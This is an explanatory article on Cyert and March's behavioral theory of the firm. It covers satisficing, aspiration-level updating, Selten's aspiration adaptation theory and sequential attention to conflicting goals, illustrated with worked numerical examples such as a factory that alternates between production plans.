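# Sequential attention to goals and the quasi-resolution of conflict in business firms

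## Why Cyert and March gave the firm several goals and no common one

Sequential attention to goals and the quasi-resolution of conflict are connected ideas about how business firms make decisions. Both come from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March, which describes firms whose goals conflict and stay in conflict. Such a firm sets a level that counts as good enough for each goal and works on whichever goal is currently causing problems, rather than calculating how much profit a given gain in sales is worth and choosing the best mix of the two. Cyert and March called this "quasi-resolution" because the firm keeps acting without ever settling the underlying disagreement.

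### The firm in the economics textbooks

Around 1960 the standard theory treated the firm as a single decision maker with a single objective. Sharma, in *Organisational Goals*, a teaching text on Cyert and March's model, sets out the assumptions: the owner runs the firm, wants only profit, and knows every alternative along with its outcome. On those assumptions the firm's problem is a piece of calculus. If it can sell q units at a price p(q), and producing them costs C(q), its profit is

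π(q) = p(q) · q − C(q),

and in the ordinary case it expands output until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue. Nobody inside the firm has anything to argue about, since there is one right answer and everyone works towards it.

Economists would say that the textbook firm has a utility function, meaning that one can give each option a number so that the firm always chooses the available option with the highest number. This describes only the pattern of its choices, and the firm need not feel anything or do any calculation. For the textbook firm, the number is profit. A firm that also cared about sales could still have a utility function if it always traded sales against profit at a fixed rate. If it treated an extra dollar of sales as worth ten cents of profit, for example, each plan's score would be its profit plus a tenth of its sales. Cyert and March described firms in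 which nobody ever settles such a rate.

Cyert and March largely accepted the standard theory for its main use, which was to predict how price and output shift when something outside the firm changes, such as a tax or a wage. Augier (2013), in *Behavioral theory of the firm*, a history of the project, reports that they were less interested in replacing this theory than in having one suited to studying how decisions are made inside firms. Sharma complains, however, that the behavioural theory does not explain how a whole industry reaches equilibrium or what happens when new competitors enter, which the textbook theory was built to explain.

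### The project at Carnegie

Cyert and March worked at the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. According to Augier, in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, they began by trying to improve models of pricing under oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Where competition is fierce, a firm that strays far from the profit-maximizing price soon loses money or customers, so its internal quarrels can have little effect on what it charges. A firm with few rivals has more room to please its own departments. Similarly, Augier reports that Oliver Williamson, then a graduate student at Carnegie, argued in a chapter of the 1963 book that the assumption of profit maximization works only where competition is strong.

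The money came from the Ford Foundation, which in the 1950s was funding a new "behavioral science" that would cut across the old disciplines. Carnegie was small enough that an economist and a political scientist could easily end up writing together. The book grew out of papers from the mid to late 1950s, with help from the graduate students Edward Feigenbaum, Julian Feldman, William Starbuck and Williamson. Augier notes that Cyert and March signed a one-page agreement with their publisher in 1958 and promised the manuscript for 1960.

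Cyert and March tried to answer the classic questions of economics, such as what price a firm sets and how much it produces, by following the steps that people in the firm actually go through. If the steps were right, a model built from them should reproduce the firm's real prices and orders. They devote a chapter to one such model, of price and output decisions in a retail department store, and report tests of it. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *The Behavioural Model of Cyert and March*, counts only four case studies and two laboratory experiments behind the theory. These are enough to show that some firms decide in this way, but far too few to estimate how common such firms are.

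### A coalition without a common goal

The theory starts from a blunt claim that Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, puts at the centre of March's work: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Firms often announce goals, but a firm's goal has to come from somewhere, and the usual ways of deriving it from its members' goals do not work.

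In a 1962 paper, "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition", March rejected two ways of giving the firm a common goal. In the first, the owner pays workers and managers a wage to do as he asks, and his goal becomes the firm's. In the second, the members agree on a superordinate goal, a higher purpose that overrides their private ones. March described the executive as a political broker who, in the passage that Gibbons quotes, cannot dissolve conflict by these means and has to keep bargaining.

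A toy example shows why sensible members do not guarantee a sensible group. Suppose a production manager ranks three plans A, B, C, a sales manager ranks them B, C, A, and a finance manager ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each manager has a utility function. The committee, if it votes on the plans in pairs, has none, because no three numbers can make A higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. (Firms seldom settle things by vote, so this illustrates the difficulty and does not describe how they work.)

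The coalition includes workers, owners, suppliers and customers as well as managers, and all of them can withhold something the firm needs. Owners want profit, workers want higher wages and better conditions, and customers want low prices, variety and quality. Sharma adds that each group's demands depend on what it has received in the past and on what comparable groups elsewhere are getting, so the demands keep changing.

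In game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, a coalition can be held together by side payments, with which members who gain from an agreement compensate those who would otherwise leave. Cyert and March thought it was wrong to picture side payments in a firm as the division of a fixed sum of winnings. Side payments inside firms take the form of personal treatment, authority and policy as well as money, and they gave particular weight to policy. A department joins the coalition in return for a commitment about what the firm will do. Gibbons quotes their statement that such payments "represent the central process of goal specification".

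Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who needs the support of a majority of the faculty. He wins it by promising to build up strategy and organizations at the expense of finance and accounting. The promise rewards his supporters, but it also changes what kind of school it is, and so partly determines the size of the gains to be shared. Gibbons argues that standard methods for dividing a coalition's gains assume that members can write binding contracts over decisions. Within organizations they often cannot, so a policy commitment has to take the place of a contract.

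Commitments of this kind are also why the goals end up inconsistent. If the firm had paid everyone in cash, an accountant could add up the payments and check the total against the money available, but policies can't be added up this way. Suppose the firm has promised the production department steady output through the year, the sales department a full range of finished goods on the shelf, and its bankers a limit on the money tied up in stock. In a good year it can keep all these promises. When demand drops, steady output fills the warehouse and the firm breaks its promise to the bankers. Nobody made a mistake in agreeing to any one of these policies, and nobody had to compare them all until demand dropped. Cyert and March therefore described goals as the outcome of continuous bargaining and learning, a process that, as Augier quotes them, "will not necessarily produce consistent goals".

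Sharma gives three reasons why a firm can be fairly stable despite constant struggle within it. The parties have limited time to bargain, last year's budget and settlement constrain this year's, and the delegation of authority keeps many questions out of the bargaining. These reasons are plausible, but researchers have examined this part of the theory less than others. In *Organizational Goals*, a review of the field, Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018) repeat an observation from 2007 that work on how goals form lags well behind work on the firm as a whole.

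### Five goals for price and output

For decisions about price and output, Cyert and March reduced this bargaining to five goals.

- The production goal is for output to stay within certain limits and run smoothly across seasons and business cycles. The production department presses it, because swings in output mean overwork at one time and layoffs at another.
- The inventory goal is for adequate stock. Production staff want raw materials on hand and sales staff want finished goods, while some firms have a separate inventory department.
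- The sales goal sets a level of sales, and it naturally falls to the sales department.
- The market share goal measures the firm against its competitors. It too belongs mostly to the selling side, which studies rivals and plans the advertising, though top managers who care about growth have an interest in it.
- The profit goal comes from top management, which has shareholders and banks to satisfy.

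The assignments for production, inventory and profit follow Sharma. They are only approximate, since one goal can have several backers and one department can want several things. The five goals are not meant to cover everything a firm might pursue, and a different decision or coalition would bring in others. Kotlar and colleagues mention family firms, where the founding family may care about keeping its authority or handing the business on to its children.

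The goals conflict in ordinary decisions. A price cut may raise sales and market share but reduce profit. Larger inventories let the sales staff fill every order and let the factory run evenly, but they cost money to hold. A firm with a utility function would have a fixed rate for trading one goal against another. Cyert and March's firm has no such rate, only five demands, each backed by a different set of people.

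### Limited reasoning and conflicting interests

An agent can act on several goals without weighing them against each other if it accepts an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This idea came from Herbert Simon, a colleague of Cyert and March at Carnegie, who called it satisficing. Someone selling a house who takes the first offer above $300,000 is satisficing. A seller who wanted the best offer would have to estimate what other offers might still come in. Satisficing saves even more effort when there are several goals, because the agent only has to check whether an option is good enough on each goal and doesn't need the common scale that finding the best option would require.

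Koutsoyiannis traces the behavioural theories of the firm to Simon's 1955 article, "A Behavioural Model of Rational Choice". *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* traces them further back, to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Simon explained satisficing by the limits of the human mind. People cannot list every alternative or compute every consequence, so they simplify. These limits are the main theme of *Organizations* (1958), which March wrote with Simon, and conflict of interest is a lesser one. Conflict is much more central to March's book with Cyert.

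Gibbons, who was a student of March's, sees a large difference between Simon's question and March's. Simon in effect asked why organizations are more rational than their members, or how an organization can arrange information and authority so that people of limited ability together get a tolerable result. That problem would remain even if everybody wanted the same thing. March asked why organizations are less rational than their members, which they could be even if everybody reasoned perfectly. Gibbons thinks that any real organization needs both perspectives, and that March's is more useful if one has to choose.

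Simon's concern about sales forecasts was that forecasting is hard. Cyert and March added that the department supplying the forecast has a stake in the decision, so it has a motive to shade the figures. The people who receive the figures know this and discount them. Gibbons reads this argument as an early version of what economists later formalized as strategic communication. Managers therefore have to handle their own firm much as they handle the outside world, by predicting it and trying to influence it. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend more time on their coalition than on the outside world, but they did not claim to have measured this.

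One can accept all of this conflict and still keep maximization, as Williamson did in his chapter of the 1963 book. His managers maximize their own interest instead of the owners' profit, so he gives up profit as the sole objective but keeps the utility function. To give up the utility function too, one also needs Cyert and March's account of how the firm handles its several goals.

Cyert and March set out that account in their summary of basic concepts, chapter 6 of the 1963 edition and chapter 7 of the 1992 second edition. They name four devices of quasi-resolution. The firm treats its goals as independent constraints, each a level to reach rather than a quantity to trade against the others. Under local rationality, each department solves its own part of the problem by its own goal. Acceptable-level decision rules let the firm adopt any option that meets the required levels, even if a better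 one exists. Through sequential attention, the firm deals with one goal now and another later, so it need not face the contradiction between them at any one time. Organizational slack underlies all four devices. It consists of the resources a firm has beyond the payments needed to keep its coalition together, and it can absorb the inconsistencies that remain.

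## Goals as separate minimum levels, and how the levels move

A firm that treats a goal as a constraint checks only whether it has reached the required level. If the goal is $100 million in sales, the firm meets it at either $101 million or $150 million and misses it at $99 million. The firm checks each goal separately, so a surplus on one does not make up for a shortfall on another. If it beats its sales goal by half but exceeds its bankers' limit on inventory, it has still missed the inventory goal. Greve, in *Structuring the situation*, a review of research in the Carnegie tradition, separates two parts of a goal. The dimension is what the goal is about, and the aspiration level is the performance below which the firm may begin to look for alternatives.

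### Simon's pass-or-fail payoffs

Simon formalised this idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the 1955 article that behavioural theories of the firm build on. Standard theory gives every possible outcome s a value V(s), which can be any number. Simon allowed only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. For a house seller with a minimum of $15,000 (at 1955 prices), any lower offer scores 0 and every other offer scores 1.

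One can object that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory here, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon had two main replies. First, offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he may never get to choose between the two prices. Second, if extra money matters less and less beyond some point, a two-valued payoff may be a fair approximation of what he wants. The second reply seems to suit inventory better than profit, because stock that no customer will ever order is of little use.

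The method greatly reduces calculation. Simon tried a version of it on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position and ignoring how much better one good move was than another. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position. Two positions are too few to test the method, but they illustrate how large a reduction he had in mind.

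For several goals, Simon replaced the single payoff with a list, V(s) = (V₁(s), V₂(s), …, Vₙ(s)), and gave each entry its own minimum kᵢ. An outcome is satisfactory if

Vᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for every i.

The decision maker first looks for a set of outcomes that pass every test, and then for an action whose possible outcomes are all in that set. Simon applied this to a person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige, and to a group whose members each have their own payoff. The group case closely fits Cyert and March's coalition, with kᵢ as the least that member i will settle for. Simon's central claim was that decision makers do not in general have the weights an economist would need to turn the list back into a single number.

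In his 1964 article "On the Concept of Organizational Goal", he took this further and identified an organization's goal with the whole set of constraints its decisions must satisfy. On this view, a firm setting a price aims to find one that satisfies all its constraints, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is "really" after profit or market share. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, cite the article for the idea that an organization's goals direct people's attention and give them a standard for judging results.

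### How minimum levels and a weighted sum choose differently

Suppose a firm must choose among four plans. It wants a profit of at least $8 million and sales of at least $100 million. A second firm gives each of the same plans a score equal to profit plus a tenth of sales.

| Plan | Profit ($m) | Sales ($m) | Weighted score | Passes both levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 80 | 24.0 | No, sales too low |
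| B | 9 | 105 | 19.5 | Yes |
| C | 11 | 115 | 22.5 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 160 | 21.0 | No, profit too low |

The firm with the weighted score picks A, because A's large profit outweighs its weak sales. The firm with minimum levels rejects A because its sales are below the minimum, and would do so even if the profit were $60 million. It also rejects D, because D's profit is below the minimum.

That leaves B and C. An acceptable-level decision rule has the firm look at options one at a time and adopt the first that passes, so the choice depends on the order in which someone puts the plans on the table. If the order is alphabetical, the firm adopts B. Plan B has the lowest weighted score of the four, and no other positive weights could make it the winner, since C has more of both profit and sales. (Whether some more complicated score could reproduce the rule is a separate question.)

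This would be a mistake if the firm had all four plans written out in a table, but firms usually don't. Somebody has to work out what each plan would do to profit and sales, and under the acceptable-level rule, nobody has to do that for C once B has passed. Simon compared the difference between finding an acceptable plan and finding the best one to a difference in linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under limits. Checking that a plan respects the limits is a different computation from finding the best plan that does. If the planner adds the required payoff as another limit, only the check is needed.

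The outcome then depends on how high the firm sets the levels. If they are too low, almost any plan passes and the firm adopts the first one suggested, while if they are too high, no plan passes. The rule doesn't guarantee that an acceptable option exists or that there is only one, and Simon dealt with both problems by letting the levels move.

### The updating rule

A decision maker with enough information could calculate the right level. In an appendix, Simon showed that the house seller's lowest acceptable price each day should equal the price he can expect on average if he keeps the house and sets his later levels well. Suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and must sell by the third day. On day three he has to take the offer he gets, which will average $250,000, so on day two he should refuse anything below $250,000. The day-two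 offer has a 50% chance of being above that level, and offers above it average $275,000. Waiting for day two is therefore worth ½ × 275,000 + ½ × 250,000 = $262,500, so he should set his day-one level at that amount.

To make this calculation, the seller must know how offers are distributed on every remaining day. Simon's more ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts. Levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, a general principle that Simon himself called vague. He noted that a decision maker who finds nothing acceptable can also widen the search before lowering the level, and that more persistent decision makers rely more on searching.

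Cyert and March gave a definite rule for firms. Let A be the aspiration level for one goal, P the firm's own performance on that goal, and C the performance of comparable firms. As Sinha and colleagues set it out, the level in period t is

A(t) = a₁·A(t−1) + a₂·P(t−1) + a₃·C(t−1), with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1.

The weight a₁ is how much of the old level carries over, a₂ is the influence of what the firm itself achieved, and a₃ is the influence of what similar firms achieved. None of the three is negative. Because they sum to one, the rule can also be written as a change:

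A(t) − A(t−1) = a₂·[P(t−1) − A(t−1)] + a₃·[C(t−1) − A(t−1)].

The level moves part of the way towards the firm's own results and part of the way towards other firms' results, and it moves slowly when a₁ is large.

Take a sales goal with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Level this year | Own sales | Comparable firms' sales | Level next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 105 | 50 + 33 + 21 = 104 |
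| 2 | 104 | 90 | 95 | 52 + 27 + 19 = 98 |
| 3 | 98 | 80 | 95 | 49 + 24 + 19 = 92 |

After a good first year, the firm raises its minimum level for sales. It then misses that level by 14, lowers it, and misses the new level by 18 the year after. If its sales stay at 80 while the other firms' sales stay at 95, the level keeps falling but stops at 86, the average of 80 and 95 weighted by a₂ and a₃. It stays above 80 because it depends partly on the sales of competitors, who are doing better.

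### Tests of the rule

Firms seldom publish their internal targets, so most researchers on this subject have never observed an aspiration level. They estimate one from past profits and industry averages, then check whether firms behave differently above and below it. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* warns that researchers may be confirming aspiration-level decision making where none is taking place, because they have not tested the theory against rivals such as rational choice.

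Sinha and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by using a business game. Teams of three to five MBA students at two universities ran a simulated battery maker for up to eight simulated years, dividing research money between an established battery technology and a new one. Each team had to enter a target for unit sales every year, which gave the researchers a direct measure of its aspiration level. The analysis covers 336 simulated firms and 1,457 firm-years.

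The researchers estimated Cyert and March's formula on these data and found a weight of 1.31 (standard error 0.51) on a team's own past performance, −0.21 (0.06) on its old target, and −0.32 (0.44) on comparison with the industry. The industry weight is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The three weights sum to 0.78, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that they sum to one. The students' targets followed their results strongly, which fits the theory, but the weight on the old target was negative when it should have been positive. If two teams had the same sales last year, the team whose target had been higher tended to set a lower target this year than the other team did.

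The rules of the game may explain this. The software bankrupts a team that misses its own target badly once or slightly several times, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that teams with unrealistic targets cut them sharply to survive. A higher target also lets a team spend more on research, so targets in this game are not only standards for judging performance. The teams had no competitors, so the researchers built a measure of comparison by multiplying each team's own sales by the growth of the whole market. Because it depends on the team's own sales, this measure can't cleanly separate the influence of other firms from the influence of the team's own experience.

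They then compared the formula with three others that researchers commonly use. The table gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better), and R², the share of variation the model accounts for.

| Model | How the firm forms its level | AIC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate levels | Keeps one level from its own past and another from its industry | 6,307.1 | 0.794 |
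| Weighted average | Merges its own past and its industry into one level | 6,324.2 | 0.791 |
| Cyert and March | Adds the old level, own results and comparable firms' results | 6,329.2 | 0.790 |
| Switching | Uses the industry figure if below it, otherwise 1.05 times its own last result | 6,896.1 | 0.689 |

Cyert and March's 1963 formula ranks third, but the top three models account for nearly the same amount of variation, and only the switching model does clearly worse. Unlike the 1963 formula, the two models ranked above it allow a firm to respond differently depending on whether performance is above or below its level. The result counts against the exact formula much more than against the idea that levels change with experience.

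Evidence from real organizations includes fewer numerical estimates, but it also suggests that the weights vary. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, used planning and performance data from the branches of a large bank. According to Sinha and colleagues, the strongest influence on a branch's new level was its previous level, the opposite of what happened in the game. Missing a branch target does not immediately bankrupt a bank, so the bank has less reason to abandon an ambitious target.

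In *Adaptive aspirations and performance heterogeneity*, Blettner, He and colleagues (2015) studied German magazines from 1972 to 2010, using the number of copies printed as the aspiration level. This is a reasonable measure because publishers must set the print run before they know how many copies will sell, and interviews with executives at a few companies supported it. They let the weights differ between magazines and over time. Magazines gave more weight to their own aspirations early in their life cycle, and also as they or their parent companies aged. Those on the verge of bankruptcy gave more weight to competitors' performance. The terms a₁, a₂ and a₃ can therefore change within a firm, and a forecaster who estimated them in quiet years would probably go wrong in a crisis.

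Cyert and March meant the rule to hold for each of the firm's goals, but nearly all the evidence that levels adapt concerns profit. Greve observes that profit is unusual because investors and analysts already compare it with past years and with other firms. Many internal goals have no readily available comparison, and it is still largely unknown whether their levels adapt in the same way.

### Why moving levels keep conflict bearable, and when they fail to

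When demand drops, a firm can no longer keep its promises of steady output, full shelves and limited stock all at once. If the levels stayed fixed, the firm would have to decide whose promise mattered most, which it has so far avoided. It can keep avoiding that decision if the levels follow performance. The firm achieved last year's results on all its goals together, so that combination was possible. If each level drifts towards last year's result, the levels drift towards a combination that the firm can reach, and nobody has to compare steady output with full shelves. This makes the firm somewhat inconsistent over time, since it may accept this year a plan it refused last year.

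Comparison with other firms can disrupt this. If a firm compares its profit with that of its most profitable rival and its sales with those of its largest, it is aiming at a combination that perhaps no firm has ever achieved. The magazines near bankruptcy are a worrying case, because they shifted their attention to competitors that were presumably doing better, which kept their standards high when their own results would have lowered them.

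The other trouble is delay. Suppose that sales at a firm and at all comparable firms fall by d dollars every year. Under the updating rule the level falls as well, but it stays above actual sales, and the gap settles at

d / (1 − a₁).

If sales fall by $10 million a year and a₁ = 0.5, the firm eventually misses its level by $20 million every year. With a₁ = 0.9, the annual miss grows towards $100 million. In a long slump, a firm with slow-moving levels misses more of its goals by wider margins each year, and every department has a grievance at once. In a boom, results exceed the levels by the same margin, and the firm can easily satisfy everyone.

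A level can long outlast the conditions that produced it, as it did at General Motors in the 1980s. Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, recounts that GM's share of the American car market fell from 49 percent in 1980 to below 40 percent in 1987. The company was still succeeding by comparison with any rival, as the largest car maker in the country and the world, and it still earned high profits. But its managers saw a crisis, because GM had been dominant since the 1920s and they had come to expect a larger share. This is one case described in hindsight, and it can't show what weights GM's managers used, but a high a₁ would produce this pattern.

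Levels that adjust readily also have problems. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulated organizations whose managers raise their levels when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are hard to find. The managers make yes-or-no decisions, and the payoff of one decision can depend on others. As Wall increased these interdependencies, the levels began to swing up and down, at times falling below zero, and the managers searched so intensely for new options that the organization risked becoming unstable. Although these results come from a simulation and not from actual firms, they suggest that levels may fail to settle when each manager adjusts separately and the managers' problems are closely linked.

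### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

Cyert and March's rule adjusts each goal's minimum level separately. It doesn't specify which goal the firm should compromise on when it can't reach them all, or which level it should raise first when it can do better. The German economist Reinhard Selten, who first published on the question with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, worked out the fullest formal answer. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explains it with the example of a firm that cares about profit and market share but can't convert one into the other.

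Each goal has a scale with a limited number of steps. A full aspiration level combines one step from each scale, for example "profit of $7 million and a 20 percent share". The decision maker does not know in advance which combinations are feasible, but can check any particular one. An urgency order determines which goal to raise first, and it can change from one combination to another. A retreat variable is the goal to lower when the present combination is not feasible.

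1. If the present combination is not feasible, lower the retreat variable one step at a time until it is.
2. Try to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is not feasible, try the next most urgent.
3. After each successful step, consult the urgency order again and repeat.
4. When no goal can go up by a step, stop and carry out the plan.

Suppose the most the firm can earn is $10 million at a 20 percent market share, $9 million at 21 percent, $7 million at 22 percent and $4 million at 23 percent, and it cannot reach a higher share. It starts at $7 million and 20 percent. Profit is the more urgent goal until it reaches $9 million, and then market share becomes more urgent. The firm moves to $8 million, then to $9 million, then to a share of 21 percent. It stops there because it cannot reach 22 percent while earning $9 million, or earn $10 million with a 21 percent share. It could equally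 have ended at $7 million and 22 percent, where no single step up is feasible either. Unlike a firm with a utility function, Selten's firm never compares the two end points. Where it ends depends on where it started and which goal was more urgent at each step.

If a slump then cuts every profit figure by $3 million, last year's combination is no longer feasible. If profit is the retreat variable, the firm lowers its profit level to $6 million, finds that it can raise neither goal from there, and stops, leaving its market share level unchanged. In a coalition, choosing the retreat variable would amount to deciding whose demand is reduced first, and the theory takes that choice as given.

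Selten's procedure requires more of the firm than a simple acceptable-level rule does. In the earlier table of four plans, a firm that began with minimum levels of $8 million in profit and $100 million in sales could stop at plan B under the simple rule. If it kept raising those levels in small enough steps, it would find that plan C allowed more of both, and end there.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory in the laboratory. In one experiment, each participant ran a monopoly for fifty periods, knowing only qualitatively how factors such as advertising and quality affected results. Participants chose their own goal variables and levels, and a computer checked and reported whether each combination was feasible, much as departments might answer top management. In a second experiment, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Participants ended a period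 with more than one goal in 92 percent of cases in the first experiment and 91 percent in the second.

The theory predicts that people raise exactly one level when there is room for improvement, lower exactly one when the levels cannot all be reached together, and otherwise move to the next period. Selten reports that participants followed this pattern much more often than chance would explain. In the monopoly, participants also tended to earn more if they kept levels for profit, quality and brand awareness together. The best of them did this in every period and earned over 94 percent of the theoretical maximum, although more capable players may simply have chosen better goals.

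The software encouraged participants to think in terms of goals and levels, and it gave them information about feasibility that a real firm would have to spend money to obtain. Selten notes that they were still free to depart from the theory, so their agreement with it is some evidence in its favor. But each participant was a single person paid according to total profit, so the several goals were only means to that end, and no participant wanted one of them for its own sake, as a production manager might want steady output.

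## How attention passes from one goal to the next

Selten's decision maker checks the whole combination of levels before taking each step. A firm that practises sequential attention instead looks for a way to meet the goal it is currently missing, and considers its other goals only when their results go wrong.

### From one missed level to the next

Cyert and March's account comes down to five steps.

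1. Results arrive, and the firm compares the result on each goal with its level. If every goal has reached its level, the firm carries on as before.
2. One result falls short, and the people responsible for that goal start looking for a remedy. Cyert and March called this problemistic search, because a problem sets it off and a solution ends it.
3. The search begins near the symptom. If orders are going out late, people look first at the shipping department and at small changes to the present schedule. They look further away only if this fails.
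4. The firm adopts the first option that it expects to bring the missed goal back to its level. Nobody checks what the option will do to the other goals.
5. Once the goal has recovered, the search stops, and it starts again when another goal falls below its level.

The test in step 4 is looser than the one in the earlier table of four plans, where the firm rejected plan A for its weak sales. A firm worried only about profit at the time would have adopted plan A, and the weak sales would have come up later as a separate problem.

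Searching near the symptom saves time, but the cause may lie elsewhere. Gaba and Joseph, in *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organizations, point out that people in different positions have different ideas about what causes what. The remedy therefore depends partly on who searches for it. A shipping supervisor with late orders will probably look at the loading dock. A senior manager may suspect the purchasing department or the sales staff's promises, and will look for a remedy that deals with several problems together.

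These steps don't make the goals consistent, but the firm can keep operating because the conflicting demands come up at different times. Cyert and March compared it to a political organization that is pressed to go both left and right, and does first one and then the other. When late deliveries are the problem, the factory is running smoothly and the production manager has no complaint. By the time he has one, deliveries have recovered and the sales manager is content. Somebody would have to compare decisions made months apart to see that each remedy caused the next problem. In those months demand has shifted and a supplier has let the firm down, so there is usually another explanation. Each decision is also easy to defend because it solved the problem it was meant to solve.

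Greve wrote in a 2008 article, quoted by Gaba and Joseph, that sequential attention spares managers mental effort and political strife, but that they accept decisions that may be worse than the best available.

### Local rationality

A firm can divide conflicting goals among departments instead of attending to them at different times. Under local rationality, the production department focuses on keeping output steady all year while the sales department focuses on deliveries. The firm can then work on both goals in the same week, because no single person has to work on both.

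The arrangement makes each manager's job much simpler. A production scheduler who only has to keep output steady doesn't need to know how much business a late order loses. This works well as long as the departments' decisions hardly affect each other. If the sales department changes the wording of its advertisements, the factory's work stays the same. But if the sales department promises a large customer that an order will arrive within six days, the factory has to work overtime, and the production manager treats the disruption to his figures as an outside event, like a power cut. He then looks for a local remedy, such as refusing rush orders after the tenth of the month, which later disrupts the sales figures.

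In his 1947 book, Simon relied on the hierarchy to deal with such conflicts between departments, since a superior can weigh both departments' demands and decide between them. Cyert and March expected less of the hierarchy. A superior who handles complaints one at a time is also attending to goals sequentially.

Sometimes a firm responds by moving the departments further apart. Gaba and Joseph describe Joseph and Wilson's 2018 study of Motorola, the electronics company, where two units with different technologies competed for the same customers and corporate money. Headquarters and the newer unit saw the new technology as an opportunity, while the established unit saw it as a threat. After open conflict between the division heads, the company separated the units, and each could then concentrate on its own technology. The established unit's managers also found time for parts of their business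 they had neglected. The company never had to settle which view was right, although it presumably paid for some duplicated work.

### A factory that changes its plan every quarter

Suppose a factory can run on either of two plans. Under plan A, it produces at a steady rate and customers wait their turn. Under plan B, it produces to order, so customers get their goods quickly but the factory is busy in some weeks and half idle in others.

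| | Variation in output | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A (steady production) | 5% | 20 days |
| Plan B (production to order) | 25% | 6 days |
| Level the firm wants | at most 10% | at most 10 days |

The production department pushes for the first goal, and the sales department pushes for the second. The firm reviews its results at the end of each quarter, and each change of plan costs $80,000 in retraining, rescheduling and new supplier contracts. The firm begins the year on plan A.

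| Quarter | Plan | Variation | Delivery | Goal the firm misses | What it does at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5% | 20 days | Delivery | Changes to B for $80,000 |
| 2 | B | 25% | 6 days | Variation | Changes to A for $80,000 |
| 3 | A | 5% | 20 days | Delivery | Changes to B for $80,000 |
| 4 | B | 25% | 6 days | Variation | Changes to A for $80,000 |

At the end of the first quarter, only delivery is below standard. The firm looks for a plan that delivers within 10 days, finds plan B and adopts it. Three months later, delivery meets the standard but output is varying by 25%, so the firm looks for a plan that varies output by at most 10%, and finds plan A. At the end of the year, the firm is back on its original plan and has spent $320,000 on changes. Each department has got what it wanted in two of the four quarters. Quarterly output variation averages 15%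 and delivery time averages 13 days, so on average the firm has missed both goals.

If the firm had checked both levels at any of these meetings, it would have rejected both plans. It would then have had to search more widely or tell one of the departments to give way. (A warehouse full of finished goods would let the factory run steadily and still ship quickly, but that takes spare resources.)

A firm with a fixed rate for trading one goal against the other would choose the same plan every quarter and pay for one change at most. Suppose one day of delivery time matters r times as much as one percentage point of variation. Moving from plan A to plan B saves 14 days and adds 20 points, so B is better if r is above about 1.43 (20/14), and A is better if r is below that. Cyert and March's firm spends $320,000 a year on changing plans but never has to settle on a value for r. That may not be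 pure waste, since a sales manager or an important customer might put up with one bad quarter but leave after two in a row.

The alternation never ends if the levels adapt only to the firm's own results. Under Cyert and March's updating rule, the level for delivery is then always a weighted average of the original 10 days and past results of 20 and 6 days. This average stays below 20, so the firm misses the goal in every quarter on plan A. Likewise, the level for variation stays below 25%, so the firm misses that goal in every quarter on plan B. The levels drift towards an average of the two plans' results, and neither plan can meet both levels. Comparison with other firms could end the alternation. If competitors took 40 days to deliver, the firm might come to regard 20 days as acceptable and stay with plan A.

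### Which goal comes next

The two-plan factory misses only one goal at a time, so it never has to choose between problems. Most firms sometimes miss several at once and do have to choose. Suppose a firm has missed four of its goals at the end of a quarter.

| Goal | Level | Result | Shortfall as a share of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | at least $8.0m | $7.6m | 5% |
| Delivery time | at most 10 days | 14 days | 40% |
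| Cash in reserve | at least $2.0m | $1.5m | 25% |
| Variation in output | at most 10% | 12% | 20% |

If the firm follows a fixed priority order with profit at the top, it works on profit. If it goes by the largest shortfall, it works on delivery. If it puts survival first, it works on cash, because a firm that can't pay its bills may not last until the next review. If its managers believe that uneven output causes the late deliveries and the overtime, which reduce profit and cash, it works on reducing variation in output.

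A firm with a fixed priority order needs no common scale for its goals. It works on the first goal on the list that it has missed, so a low-priority goal gets attention only when every goal above it is satisfied. This resembles a lexicographic order, which ranks options by the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, but the two can lead to different choices. If the two-plan factory puts steady output first and starts on plan A, it finds that output is steady, moves on to delivery, and adopts plan B without checking the effect on output. A firm with a lexicographic order would reject plan B because it is worse on the most important goal, and the sales department's delivery goal would remain unmet.

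Turning first to the goal with the largest shortfall sounds more responsive, but the firm has to define "largest." In the table, delivery has the largest shortfall as a percentage of its level. In dollars, cash is $500,000 short and profit is $400,000 short, while delivery has no figure unless someone assigns a dollar value to each day of waiting. If the sales department measured the share of orders that arrived on time instead of the average wait, delivery's percentage shortfall would change, and its rank might too. The rule therefore brings back a small part of the comparison between goals that the firm was trying to avoid, although the firm only has to rank the shortfalls and doesn't need a full rate of exchange between goals.

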